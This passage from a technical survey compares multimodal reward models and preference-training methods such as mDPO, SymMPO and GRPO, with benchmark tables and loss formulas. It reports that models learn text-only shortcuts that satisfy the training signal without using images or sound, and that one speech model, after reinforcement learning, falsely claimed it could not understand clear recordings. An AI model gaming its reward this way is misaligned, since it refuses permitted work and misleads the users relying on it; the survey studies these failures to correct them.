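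Next, in a bridging step, the model writes several critiques from a caption, and the developers keep the most confident one that agrees with the majority verdict. The model then learns to produce both the caption and that critique from the image or clip. Finally, the developers train the model with reinforcement learning on 20,000 pairs with the original images and videos.

Wang and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter model on VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,250 pairs that covers general image questions, hallucination and reasoning. It reached 75.9% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for a generative model trained only on the multimodal pairs and 64.3% for a scoring model trained on the same pairs. Removing the text stage lowered accuracy to 68.8%, though this also removed the written critiques that taught the format. Removing the final stage, which used real images, lowered it only to 72.6%.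 A model can evidently learn much of the skill of judging answers about images from text.

#### Comparing the two types

*Omni-Reward* also trained a generative model, Omni-RewardModel-R1, with GRPO. It scored 60.2% on the paper's own benchmark, compared with 65.4% for the paper's scoring model. But the generative model was trained on only 10,000 pairs, started from a different base model and could not take audio, so this comparison doesn't show which type is better.

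*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison by using the same base model and about 200,000 pairs for each type. It used both VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench, which has about 5,000 pairs and also covers knowledge, safety and coding.

| Type | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 75.6% | 64.5% |
| Generative, names the winner only | 73.1% | 69.3% |
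| Generative, reasons first, before reinforcement learning | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Generative, reasons first, after reinforcement learning (R1-Reward) | 71.4% | 82.2% |

R1-Reward's lead on the second benchmark came largely from safety, where it scored 99.6% against 42.9%, and coding, where it scored 79.6% against 49.3%. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the scoring model lacked training data in these areas. They were partly right, since their final scoring model, trained on far more data, reached 81.5% on safety. It reached only 50.3% on coding, about what guessing would give, though the new data included little about code.

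### Different modalities and stated criteria

Most reward model benchmarks cover text and images. *Omni-Reward*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, covers nine tasks across text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each of its 3,725 pairs comes with a written criterion, such as whether a description follows the order of events in a video. Three doctoral students independently labelled every pair as a win for one side or a tie. The team discarded 23% of the instances because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators disagreed, so the benchmark leaves out many of the hardest cases.

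The team tested 35 other models, including general-purpose models and specialised reward models. The table gives their average accuracy on each task alongside that of Omni-RewardModel-BT. A judge chooses among three labels when ties are allowed. Excluding ties removes the tied pairs, and guessing gets half of the remaining pairs right.

| Task | Pairs | Other models, ties allowed | Other models, ties excluded | Omni-RewardModel-BT, ties excluded |
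|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers to text | 417 | 67.3% | 78.4% | 85.8% |
| Answers about images | 528 | 55.5% | 68.6% | 72.8% |
| Answers about video | 443 | 63.0% | 73.8% | 79.5% |
| Answers about audio | 357 | 59.7% | 66.4% | 75.5% |
| Text-to-image | 509 | 55.3% | 64.6% | 67.1% |
| Text-to-video | 529 | 55.6% | 66.6% | 72.8% |
| Text-to-audio | 411 | 34.8% | 52.6% | 66.4% |
| Text-to-3D | 302 | 54.0% | 63.5% | 77.7% |
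| Image editing | 229 | 48.6% | 58.1% | 65.7% |

Reward models work much better for text and images than for less common modalities, an unevenness the paper calls modality imbalance. With ties excluded, the other models were right about text answers 26 percentage points more often than about generated audio, where they were barely better than guessing. Only six of them could accept audio. The models were also weak on text-to-3D and image editing.

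Among the other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall accuracy, with 66.5% when ties were allowed and 76.7% when they were excluded. Omni-RewardModel-BT reached 65.4% and 73.7%, but the first figure is inflated. For a scoring model, two responses count as tied when their scores are close, and the team chose the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy on the test itself.

A reward model may improve in a modality without more training data from it. Omni-RewardModel-BT had no audio pairs in its training data, yet its accuracy on answers about audio rose from the base model's 69.8% to 75.5%. Training on text pairs alone raised it to 74.6%. On answers about images, however, text pairs raised accuracy only from 66.1% to 67.2%, while pairs about images raised it to 73.7%.

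#### When the criterion reverses the preference

Suppose one answer says a recording has a melancholic piano theme in 3/4 time, and another calls the same recording a sad-sounding classical piece. Someone who wants technical musical vocabulary will prefer the first, and someone writing for a general audience will prefer the second. A reward model that learned a single overall preference will rank the answers wrongly for one of them.

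*Omni-Reward* measured the effect by first asking models which answer they preferred without any criterion. It then compared their accuracy on pairs where the criterion agreed with that preference and pairs where the criterion favored the other answer. Accuracy was lower when the criterion went against the model's preference, by 26 points for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Training can reduce this problem. For 69,000 of the training pairs, GPT-4o wrote a criterion that favoured one of the two responses, and other models checked that the label fitted the criterion. Without these pairs, Omni-RewardModel-BT's overall accuracy fell from 73.7% to 65.9% with ties excluded. With a model trained this way, developers can change the criterion in the prompt instead of training a new reward model for each kind of user. However, someone still has to state the criterion, which a user's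 thumbs-up doesn't include.

### What matters when building a reward model

Zhang and colleagues changed one part of a scoring model at a time. On VL-RewardBench, a reward head with one layer reached 71.2% accuracy, and one with two layers and a nonlinear function between them reached 76.5%. Accuracy fell to 71.4% with three layers and was 73.5% with five. This irregular pattern suggests that some of the difference is chance variation between training runs, although the two-layer head also did best on a second benchmark.

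They also tested two common adjustments to the scores. Because the Bradley-Terry loss leaves the overall level of the scores free to drift, one adjustment adds a penalty that keeps it near zero:

penalty = λ × (score of chosen + score of rejected)²

Accuracy generally fell as the weight λ rose from 0 to 0.1. The other adjustment divides each score by the logarithm of the response's length to counter a bias towards long answers. It brought no improvement, and the final model uses neither adjustment.

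The choice of data mattered more than its quantity. The team trained a separate model on each of 11 data sets and averaged each model's accuracy over three multimodal benchmarks. The model trained on two million image pairs averaged 64.0%, while the one trained on 200,000 pairs from several multimodal sources averaged 74.0%. A model trained on 63,000 text-only pairs averaged 71.5%.

But the text-only sets did not teach models to check answers against images. On the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench, models trained on them scored 58% to 63%, compared with 92% and 96% for models trained on two sets of image pairs. The text sets did better on safety and mathematics, where the wording and logic of two answers often show which is better. Learning to judge wording and logic is useful, but it could also let a reward model do well on a multimodal benchmark without using the images.

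Adding multimodal pairs did not, however, improve a model's judgement of text-only answers, and text models trained on the same text pairs judged those answers better. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using separate reward models for text-only and multimodal prompts.

Average multimodal accuracy rose modestly with model size, from 77.9% at 3 billion parameters to 80.2% at 7 billion and 81.1% at 32 billion. Averaging the scores of two different models gave 82.6%, compared with 81.0% for the better model alone. Weighting the average based on each model's accuracy on held-out pairs did no better than the simple average.

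#### Leaving out ambiguous pairs

Yang and colleagues found that a small, clear set of pairs can be enough for reinforcement learning. They began with a generative model that had already learned from 100,000 written critiques. For each of 17,000 further pairs, they measured how uncertain the model was about its verdict, using entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the probability of each possible word at the point where the model names the better answer. The entropy is 0.69 if the model gives each answer a probability of 50%, and 0.20 if it gives one answer 95%. On a test with 80,000 pairs, accuracy fell as entropy rose. High entropy can mean that a pair is hard, that its label is wrong, or that neither answer is clearly better.

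They then trained the model on only the 2,500 pairs with the lowest entropy:

| Reinforcement learning data | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 69.3% |
| All 17,000 pairs | 71.4% |
| 2,500 lowest-entropy pairs | 71.1% |
| The same 2,500, in order of rising entropy | 77.2% |
| 2,500 highest-entropy pairs | 69.0% |

Selection alone, using about 15% of the pairs, matched training on the full data set, and most of the improvement came from ordering the pairs from clear to less clear. Training on the most ambiguous pairs left the model slightly worse than it was without reinforcement learning. The method needs no extra labels, but it removes close comparisons, and a policy that is already good will produce many of them.

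### Judging against a rubric

*Omni-RRM* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) requires the reward model to compare two answers on fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety before it picks the better one. Otherwise, a critique might cover only one obvious fault. The same five criteria apply to images, video and audio. A developer can see, for example, that an answer lost on accuracy despite being more fluent.

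AI models, rather than people, labelled the training data. For each question, the team paired an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model, without assuming that the stronger model's was better. GPT-4o-mini and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro scored both answers and wrote reasons under each criterion. The team discarded pairs on which the two judges disagreed about the winner or gave very different scores. This left 41,000 pairs, of which 17,000 concern images, 12,200 video and 11,800 audio. The team first trained the reward model to imitate the judges' reasons, then used GRPO to reward the right verdict, the right format and reasons consistent with the verdict.

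The rubric improved accuracy as well as readability. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 71.8% across the three modalities, compared with 64.4% when trained without the rubric and 61.0% for the untrained base model. The paper's abstract lists the gain over the base model as 17.7% absolute, but that is the relative gain, and the absolute gain is 10.8 points. The rubric helped most on image preferences, where it added 12.3 points on Multimodal RewardBench, and least on audio, where it added 2.5.

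Kong and colleagues also trained 3-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of modalities. Training on audio pairs alone raised accuracy on video from 58.1% to 65.8%. Training on all three modalities raised it only a little further, to 67.4%. Dropping any modality lowered accuracy on the others too, which the team takes as evidence that judging skills transfer between modalities. But the smaller mixtures also contained fewer pairs, so having less data may explain part of the loss.

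The video and audio tests are both weaker than they look. The video test uses ShareGPT-Video, whose labels the paper describes as human ratings. But *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (2024), which introduced the data, took its labels from a language model, as its title indicates. For audio, the team found no suitable set of preferences about real recordings, so they converted written prompts from a text preference data set to synthetic speech and kept the original labels. The model's score of 66.8% therefore reflects how well it understands clear speech and judges text. The test doesn't measure how well it handles background noise, music or tone of voice.

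### Does benchmark accuracy predict better training?

The newest results depend heavily on the benchmark. The table gives equal weight to each category of task, except where noted.

| Judge | Type | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward (2025) | Generative | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| BaseReward (2025) | Scoring | 80.9% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, as tested for MSRL (2026) | General-purpose model | 73.4% | 91.1% |
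| MSRL, 8 billion parameters (2026) | Generative | 75.9% | 80.5% |
| Model trained on low-entropy pairs (2026) | Generative | 75.0% | 84.3% of all pairs |

Wang and colleagues report that R1-Reward scores 80.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, just below their own model, MSRL. They list its score on the general and reasoning tasks as 58.8%, but the separate scores that Zhang and colleagues report for those tasks average 78.6%. Replacing 58.8% with 78.6% puts R1-Reward ahead of MSRL.

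For video, MSRL reached 85.5% on ShareGPT-Video, or 87.3% with a majority vote over 16 critiques. Omni-RRM's 80.2% isn't directly comparable, because it was tested only on pairs with a large difference in rating.

No reward model leads on every benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro is far ahead on Multimodal RewardBench but behind a 7-billion-parameter scoring model from 2025 on VL-RewardBench. *Omni-Reward* ranked ten models on its own benchmark and on VL-RewardBench, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.46. A developer's choice of reward model could therefore depend on which benchmark they consulted.

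#### A test with reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on the job they exist to do. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using eight responses to each prompt and a different reward each time. One reward was a rule that gave 1 for an exact match with the known answer and 0 otherwise. Higher is better in every column:

| Reward | Conversation (WildVision) | Mathematics (MathVista) | Perception (MME-RealWorld) | Hallucination |
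|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.4 | 61.8 | 45.2 | 43.1 |
| Exact match | 46.4 | 63.1 | 45.7 | 46.3 |
| R1-Reward | 51.4 | 61.2 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| BaseReward | 54.0 | 60.9 | 46.4 | 45.4 |
| Exact match and BaseReward | 54.0 | 64.3 | 48.3 | 47.5 |

BaseReward produced a better policy than R1-Reward on seven of nine measures, although the paper's text states that it did so on all nine. BaseReward also scores higher on VL-RewardBench, but R1-Reward is well ahead on Multimodal RewardBench. Most of the differences between the policies are small, and the paper reports only one result for each reward, so this is only modest evidence that VL-RewardBench predicts training results better than Multimodal RewardBench. Used alone, both reward models also left the policy slightly worse at mathematics than before.

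A reward model's speed also affects its usefulness. BaseReward scores each of the eight responses to a prompt separately. R1-Reward can only compare pairs, and its result can depend on which response comes first, so the team ran every pair in both orders. That took 56 comparisons per prompt, each with its own written reasoning, and the team spent much of the training time waiting for rewards.

The combination with the exact-match rule worked best overall. It gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. For any other answer, it converts BaseReward's score into a number between 0 and 1:

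reward = 1 / (1 + e^−score)

A weakness of this approach is that the overall level of the scores is arbitrary. Suppose one response in four is correct and the wrong ones score 3, 2 and 1. The wrong answers' rewards are 0.95, 0.88 and 0.73, and GRPO gives the best of them a positive advantage of 0.60, so training makes it more likely. If all three scores were six points lower, the Bradley-Terry loss would be the same, but every wrong answer would have a negative advantage. The penalty would have helped to set the level, but Zhang and colleagues dropped it because it lowered benchmark accuracy.

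#### Choosing among several answers

A reward model can also improve answers without training the policy. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers to a question and the reward model picks one. Kong and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Omni-7B write five answers to each question and used Omni-RRM to choose one. Compared with taking the most common answer, this raised accuracy by 0.6 points on image questions, 0.9 on video questions and 1.7 on questions about audio and video together. Omni-RRM beat its own base model by 9 to 15 points on the image and video preference benchmarks, so little of that advantage carried over to best-of-n selection.

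This may be partly because the two tasks differ in difficulty. Benchmark pairs often come from different models and have a clear winner, partly because benchmark makers remove cases where annotators disagree. Five answers from one model are more alike, and a majority vote already catches many of the model's occasional mistakes. To improve on that vote, the reward model has to recognise a correct answer that most of the others contradict. Kong and colleagues cite theoretical work on text models which finds that alignment depends mainly on how accurately a reward model ranks the best responses, and an average over clear-cut pairs is a poor measure of that accuracy.

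## Preference training that ignores the image or sound

Suppose an annotator looks at a photograph of a kitchen and prefers "the clock shows ten past nine" to "the clock shows noon." The label depends on the photograph. But if the preferred answers in the data set also tend to be longer, or to contain fewer side remarks, a model can predict most labels from the wording alone. Testing on more pairs from the same source doesn't expose this text-only shortcut, because the same pattern holds there.

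### Reward models that do well without the image

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, looked for such shortcuts in VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. All three data sets consist mostly of questions about images and requests for descriptions, but their labels come from different sources: GPT-4V's scores, mistakes that GPT-4V planted, and human corrections. The team trained a separate scoring reward model on each data set, always starting from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, and tested it on held-out pairs from all three:

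| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on pairs from the data set they had trained on, and 68.1% across the six combinations in which the training and test data sets differed. The model trained on POVID had perfect accuracy on POVID but did slightly worse than chance on RLHF-V.

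The team then trained and tested reward models without images. These models lost only 1.2 points on average on familiar data, so most of the labels can be predicted from the wording of the answers alone. A model with access to the images might still not rely on the wording, so the team also tested models that had been trained with images, but hid the images during the test. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

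Neither data set size nor answer length explains much of the problem. When the team cut VLFeedback from 79,000 instructions to 3,000, accuracy on the other two data sets fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%. The chosen answer is the longer one in 68% of RLHF-V pairs, 60% of VLFeedback pairs and 32% of POVID pairs, so a model that learned to prefer longer or shorter answers from one set could choose wrongly on another. But the text-only models did only slightly worse on test sets where the longer answer won as often as the shorter one.

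Li, Wen and colleagues estimated how much the shortcuts hurt on unfamiliar data by using a text-only reward model as a stand-in for the shortcuts. They split an unfamiliar test set into the pairs this model judged correctly and the pairs it got wrong, then compared the ordinary reward model's accuracy on the two groups. Accuracy was lower on the second group by 14.2 to 57.5 percentage points, with an average drop of 39.5, which they call shortcut-failure degradation.

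Some of that gap would appear even without shortcuts, because closely matched pairs and wrongly labelled pairs are difficult for any reward model. Splitting the test set by the errors of a second model that does see the images would show how much of the gap these pairs explain. The small drop in performance from hiding the images is more direct evidence of shortcuts, though it was measured only on data similar to the training data.

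#### How POVID gives the answer away

When GPT-4V inserted mistakes into POVID's rejected answers, it often added description that the question had not asked for. For a question about the colour of a bus, for example, the original answer might be "The bus is red", and the altered one "The bus is blue, and passengers are waving from the windows". A reward model can then learn to identify the worse answer by its unrequested detail, without having to check the colour in the image.

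Li, Wen and colleagues slightly reworded both answers in one such pair, and both the ordinary reward model and the text-only one stopped scoring the correct answer higher. This is only one example, but the text-only model's 99.5% accuracy on POVID shows that the wording contains clues in almost every pair.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on text-only pairs, and their results show that learning from text is not harmful in itself. A learned pattern is a shortcut only if it stops working when the data change.

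#### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Removing every shortcut by hand is impractical, since annotators may not notice the patterns that a model picks up. Li, Wen and colleagues instead train two reward models side by side, one with images and one without, and use the text-only model to decide how much each pair counts in training the other:

weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + multimodal loss)

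Suppose the multimodal model gives the human's choice a probability of 80%, which is a loss of 0.22. If the text-only model gives it 95%, its loss is 0.05 and the pair gets a weight of 0.19. If the text-only model gives it 30%, its loss is 1.20 and the weight is 0.84. The pair counts more than four times as much in the second case, because the wording alone would have led to the wrong choice. Developers discard the text-only model after training, so the reward model is no slower to use.

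The method raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. It also added 6.4 points on unfamiliar data for a 2-billion-parameter model and 6.8 points for a 4-billion-parameter one. Giving the reward model more detailed images helped less. Doubling the maximum number of image sections from 6 to 12 barely changed the shortcut measure.

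The reweighted reward models also picked better answers than the ordinary ones in all nine combinations of training set and benchmark. For each question, InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers, a reward model picked one, and GPT-4o scored it. On MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, the answers picked by an ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V scored 39.9, below the 43.4 that InternVL2-8B scored with no selection. The answers picked by the reweighted version scored 44.5.

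Reweighting can give mislabeled pairs much more weight than easy ones. If both models give the human's choice a probability of 30%, the formula gives the pair a weight of 0.5, and a wrong label is one common reason for both models to favor the other response. The method also needs some pairs whose wording alone doesn't show which response is preferred, and POVID has very few.

*Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025), a review, describes a related failure in speech. After reinforcement learning, a model in the Step-Audio project asked users to repeat themselves, or said it could not understand recordings that were clear. Such a reply is plausible for any recording, so a reward model can't score it correctly without using the audio. The developers added these replies as rejected examples in the next round of reward model training.

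### Policies that learn the same preference for every image

In DPO, the policy can take the same shortcut. For *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training without the images. They tested both versions on MMHalBench, a set of 96 questions about images whose answers GPT-4 marks from 0 to 6. The version trained without images did about as well, or slightly better. The team calls this unconditional preference, because the policy learns to favour one wording over another whatever the image shows. However, ordinary DPO had raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little improvement that the images could have explained.

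A policy can lower the DPO loss without using the image. Suppose training raises the log probability of the chosen answer by 1 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 1, whether the policy sees the true image or a useless fragment of it. The margin is 2 in both cases. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to −log σ(0.2), or 0.598. It would fall by the same amount if the policy had used the image to reach that margin.

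The mDPO method adds a second comparison, in which the answer stays the same and only the image changes:

image loss = −log σ( β × [ gain with true image − gain with damaged image ] )

Here the gain is log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)), the rise in the chosen answer's log probability since the start of training. In the example the gain is 1 with either image, so the bracket is zero and the image loss stays at 0.693. Training can lower this loss only by making the gain larger with the true image than with the damaged one.

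A third term, the anchor, deals with a weakness of DPO in general. DPO rewards only the gap between two answers, so the policy can widen the gap while making both less likely. If the chosen answer's log probability falls by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 3, the margin is again 2 and the DPO loss is again 0.598. The anchor looks at the chosen answer alone:

anchor loss = −log σ( β × gain with true image − δ )

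The team set δ to zero. The anchor loss is then 0.644 if the log probability of the chosen answer rises by 1 and 0.744 if it falls by 1. The full mDPO loss is the sum of the three terms. The team tested Bunny with each combination:

| Training | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench answers with hallucinations | Descriptions with hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
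| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO and image loss | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| All three (mDPO) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The image loss helped more than the anchor, and using both raised the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Adding preference pairs improved mDPO but not DPO.

About half of mDPO's lead over DPO on MMHalBench came from one of the eight question types, in which the question assumes something false about the image. DPO scored 1.50 on these questions and mDPO scored 4.17. Looking at the image matters for this type of question, but each type has only about a dozen questions. Both methods made Bunny worse at questions about the attributes of objects.

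Some of the fall in Bunny's hallucinations may also come from its descriptions mentioning fewer objects. On AMBER, another benchmark, they mentioned 75.6% of the objects in the images before training and 67.4% after mDPO. With LLaVA 1.5, the share of objects mentioned hardly changed after mDPO, but the share of descriptions with hallucinations fell from 34.7% to 24.5%. With ordinary DPO, that share was 34.5%.

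### What a damaged image teaches

The image loss depends only on a difference, which the policy can increase by making the chosen answer more likely with the true image or less likely with the damaged one. If the answer's log probability stays the same with the true image and falls by 2 with the damaged one, the image loss drops to 0.598. A policy could therefore reduce this loss by learning to recognise damaged images and making every confident sentence less likely for them, without learning to read the clock. The anchor doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the true image.

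Studies disagree about which kind of rejected image works best. Wang, Zhou and colleagues got the best results from random crops covering less than 20% of the original. The share of Bunny's descriptions containing hallucinated objects was 27.0% with these crops, 33.7% with larger crops and 40.7% with unrelated photographs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues argue that an unrelated photograph is too easy to tell apart from the right one. But in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) found that crops and black images worked less well than noisy, generated or similar images.

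Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, raise the same objection to generated images. A picture made from a caption usually differs from the original photograph in style, lighting and background, and a policy can use any of these differences to tell which image to reject. The team therefore edited the originals instead. One model planned a small change, such as removing an object or altering its colour, an image editor carried it out, and the first model checked the result and discarded failures. The team also rewrote the answer to match, changing as few words as possible. This produced 19,453 examples. On a scale where identical images score 100, the edited images averaged 94.7 for similarity to the originals, and generated images averaged 72.9.

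The team trained two vision-language models with each of five existing methods, including DPO and mDPO, on both kinds of data. The edited images gave a higher average score across five benchmarks in all ten cases, but only by 0.08 to 1.23 points. Judging by these benchmarks, differences in style seem to account for a small part of these methods' shortcomings.

#### A term that no longer cancels

Comparing images also breaks a step in the derivation of DPO, which cancels an unknown term that depends only on the prompt. In a multimodal model the image is part of the prompt, so two images give two different unknown terms, and the image loss leaves out the difference between them. Liu, Song and colleagues point this out, as do Deng and colleagues. The omitted difference acts like an arbitrary offset that varies from one training example to the next.

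How much this matters in practice is unclear. When Deng and colleagues replaced the comparison of answers with a comparison of images, average scores fell by 1.97 points with generated images and 0.56 with edited ones. But that change also removed the rejected answer from training, which could have lowered scores on its own.

Liu, Song and colleagues avoid the problem with SymMPO. They pair each photograph with a similar one and obtain a good answer to the same question for each. Training then favours each photograph's own answer over the answer for the other photograph. Each comparison involves only one image, so the unknown terms cancel.

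This arrangement also makes a text-only shortcut useless for these pairs, because every answer is chosen once and rejected once. If a policy ignored the photographs and favoured the first answer by a margin of 2, its loss would be 0.598 on one comparison and 0.798 on the other. The total would be 1.396, slightly more than the 1.386 it would have with no preference. This doesn't hold for the full method, which also includes an ordinary DPO term.

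The team trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 with all three methods on 21,400 examples:

| Training | Descriptions with hallucinated objects | MMHalBench answers with hallucinations | Accuracy on AMBER questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 56.2% | 71.8% |
| DPO | 12.9% | 49.0% | 71.3% |
| mDPO | 19.9% | 50.0% | 80.6% |
| SymMPO | 19.5% | 42.7% | 82.6% |

Both methods that compare images did much better than DPO on AMBER's short questions and clearly worse on free descriptions. Liu, Song and colleagues suggest the descriptions were worse because the captions behind the training answers missed fine visual details. That can't fully explain it, because DPO learned from answers made in the same way and still did best on descriptions. DPO evidently helped this model write descriptions, even if it didn't improve its answers to direct questions about the image.

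Deng and colleagues solve the cancellation problem in another way. They give the policy both images at once with an instruction such as "respond based on the first image", so both answers have exactly the same prompt. An extra loss transfers what the policy learns this way to ordinary prompts with one image. The method beat the best alternative by about 1.2 points on one vision-language model and by less than 0.5 on another. On AMBER's questions about relations between objects, both models did worse after training than before, perhaps because only 4% of the edits changed a relation. As in the audio experiments described below, the anchor was important, and removing it lowered the score by 2.2 points.

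### Several rejected images at once

One rejected image can teach the policy only one kind of difference. If the true photograph shows a red apple and the rejected one a green apple, the policy may learn to check the colour but not whether the fruit is an apple. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced MISP-DPO, which compares the true image with three others. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry to more than two options, and the loss becomes:

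image loss = log( 1 + e^a₁ + e^a₂ + e^a₃ )

Each a is β times the gain with that rejected image minus the gain with the true one. For a policy that ignores images, all three a values are zero and the loss is log 4, or 1.386. If the policy learns to tell the true image from two of the rejected images but not from the third, the loss can't fall below log 2, or 0.693.

The rejected images are photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. To choose them, the team describes how each candidate differs from the true image as a combination of a few learned features, which may correspond to features such as object, colour or layout. It then picks three candidates that differ from it in different ways. Performance peaked at three images, and on one benchmark five did worse.

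The researchers trained three models on RLHF-V's corrections. This table gives the share of MMHalBench answers with hallucinations:

| Training | LLaVA 1.5, 7B | Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 22.3% | 18.1% |
| DPO | 37.5% | 18.8% | 11.5% |
| mDPO | 49.8% | 21.3% | 14.9% |
| Three random photographs | 36.5% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| MISP-DPO | 32.3% | 13.5% | 11.5% |

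Choosing the photographs carefully worked better than choosing them at random, but on the strongest model, MISP-DPO only matched DPO, which doesn't compare images.

The weak results for mDPO contradict the original ones, but the test did not closely replicate the original experiment. It used a rejected image made by a diffusion model instead of the small crop that had worked best, and set β to 0.1 for mDPO but 0.5 for MISP-DPO. With 96 questions, a difference of three percentage points is only about three answers. Still, mDPO's advantage over DPO depends on the data, the rejected images and the settings.

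### The same failure with sound and video

In *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Cosgrove, Grace and Wang (2026) applied mDPO's three losses to Qwen2-Audio, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about recordings. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday sounds rose from 56.0% to 71.4% on the validation set. Removing the loss that compares intact and damaged audio lowered accuracy to 68.9%, while removing the anchor loss lowered it to 64.0%. In the original mDPO experiments with images, the comparison loss had mattered more than the anchor loss.

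This may be because the chosen answer is a single letter, and the anchor makes that letter more likely, much as supervised fine-tuning would. The experiments include no model fine-tuned only on the correct letters, so they don't show how much of the 15-point improvement came from preference learning, or whether any came from better use of the audio.

The team also compared five ways of damaging a recording: silencing it, playing it backwards, adding noise, removing short stretches, and removing frequency bands. Each gave between 66.6% and 67.4% accuracy on the multiple-choice test set. Rejecting three kinds of damaged recording in turn gave 70.0%, but also tripled the number of training examples. Playing recordings backwards gave barely higher accuracy than adding noise (44.1% against 43.8%) on questions about the order and timing of sounds, where one would expect it to help most.

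On a separate set of yes-or-no questions about whether a sound occurs, reversed recordings worked best, raising accuracy from 55.6% to 83.0%. Silence raised it to 81.3%. An existing method that adjusts the model's output by contrasting it with the output for degraded audio, without any training, reached 76.7%.

These results support the worry about damage detection. A recording of a barking dog played backwards still contains a dog, so "yes" remains the right answer, yet the loss makes "yes" less likely. If the right answer is "no", it is still right when the recording is silenced. Training helped in both cases, even though the damaged audio often didn't contradict the chosen answer.

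For video, *VistaDPO* (2025) points out that earlier methods used ordinary DPO and compared only the wording of answers. It adds preferences about the clip itself, covering where objects are and when events happen. *TEMPLE* (2025) notes that several other projects build their preference pairs from a model's responses to corrupted clips. These pairs raise the same doubts as those built from damaged photographs.

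#### Guessing the sound from the picture

A model that processes both video and audio can take another shortcut by inferring sounds from the picture. Shown a silent police car, it may report a siren. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (Baid, Xue and Grauman, 2026) found that adding video frames lowered one such model's accuracy on questions about sound from 76.8% to 74.0%, while adding sound raised its accuracy on questions about the picture from 61.5% to 77.2%. Ordinary DPO may not help, because sights and sounds usually occur together, so a policy can often produce the preferred description of a sound from the video alone.

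Adding noise to the soundtrack doesn't solve this either, since the noisy version still roughly matches the picture. Baid and colleagues replace the soundtrack with one from another clip and build two kinds of pair:

- In the first kind, the policy sees one clip, hears the sound of another and has to describe what it hears. The chosen answer describes the actual sound, and the rejected answer describes the picture.
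- In the second kind, the answer is the original clip's description, and training makes it more likely with the original soundtrack than with the replacement.

Each kind of pair has its own possible shortcut. Descriptions of sounds and of pictures use different words, so a policy could separate the answers in the first kind by their wording. In the second, it could detect that the soundtrack doesn't fit the picture without identifying the sound. Using both kinds makes either shortcut alone less effective, and the team also varies how badly the replacement soundtrack fits. The paper reports fewer invented sounds on three models. However, about 40% of the training pairs came from an earlier method that uses noise and ordinary text preferences, so the swapped soundtracks may not account for all of the improvement.

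Making a model rely less on one input doesn't guarantee a better balance between inputs. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) used DPO to train a model on 1,834 pairs in which the chosen answer was factually correct and the rejected answer followed a misleading image. Before training, when an image and a text conflicted, the model mostly followed whichever came last. Training made it follow misleading images less often. But when the image came last, the model's bias towards it shrank only slightly, and when the text came last, its bias towards the text grew.

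Models trained with reinforcement learning can also take these shortcuts. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), a model that could read a caption of each training image earned the reward but gained much less visual skill. None of the six reinforcement learning variants in *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) stopped a model from confusing what it saw with what it heard.

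## Reinforcement learning for answers that depend on seeing or hearing

Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward needs no preference labels, so it avoids the text-only shortcuts those labels can contain. But the reward depends only on the final answer. When a question concerns an image or a recording, mistakes often occur earlier in the response, where the model describes the image or recording.

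### One update, step by step

Suppose the prompt is a photograph of a station timetable and the question "How many minutes does the last train take?" The last train leaves at 22:40 and arrives at 23:25, so the correct answer is 45. The train before it leaves at 21:40 and arrives at 22:25. A GRPO update on this prompt has four steps:

1. The policy writes four answers to the same photograph and question.
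2. A program extracts the final number from each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 45 and 0 otherwise.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, 0.5, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, also 0.5.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in the answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others.

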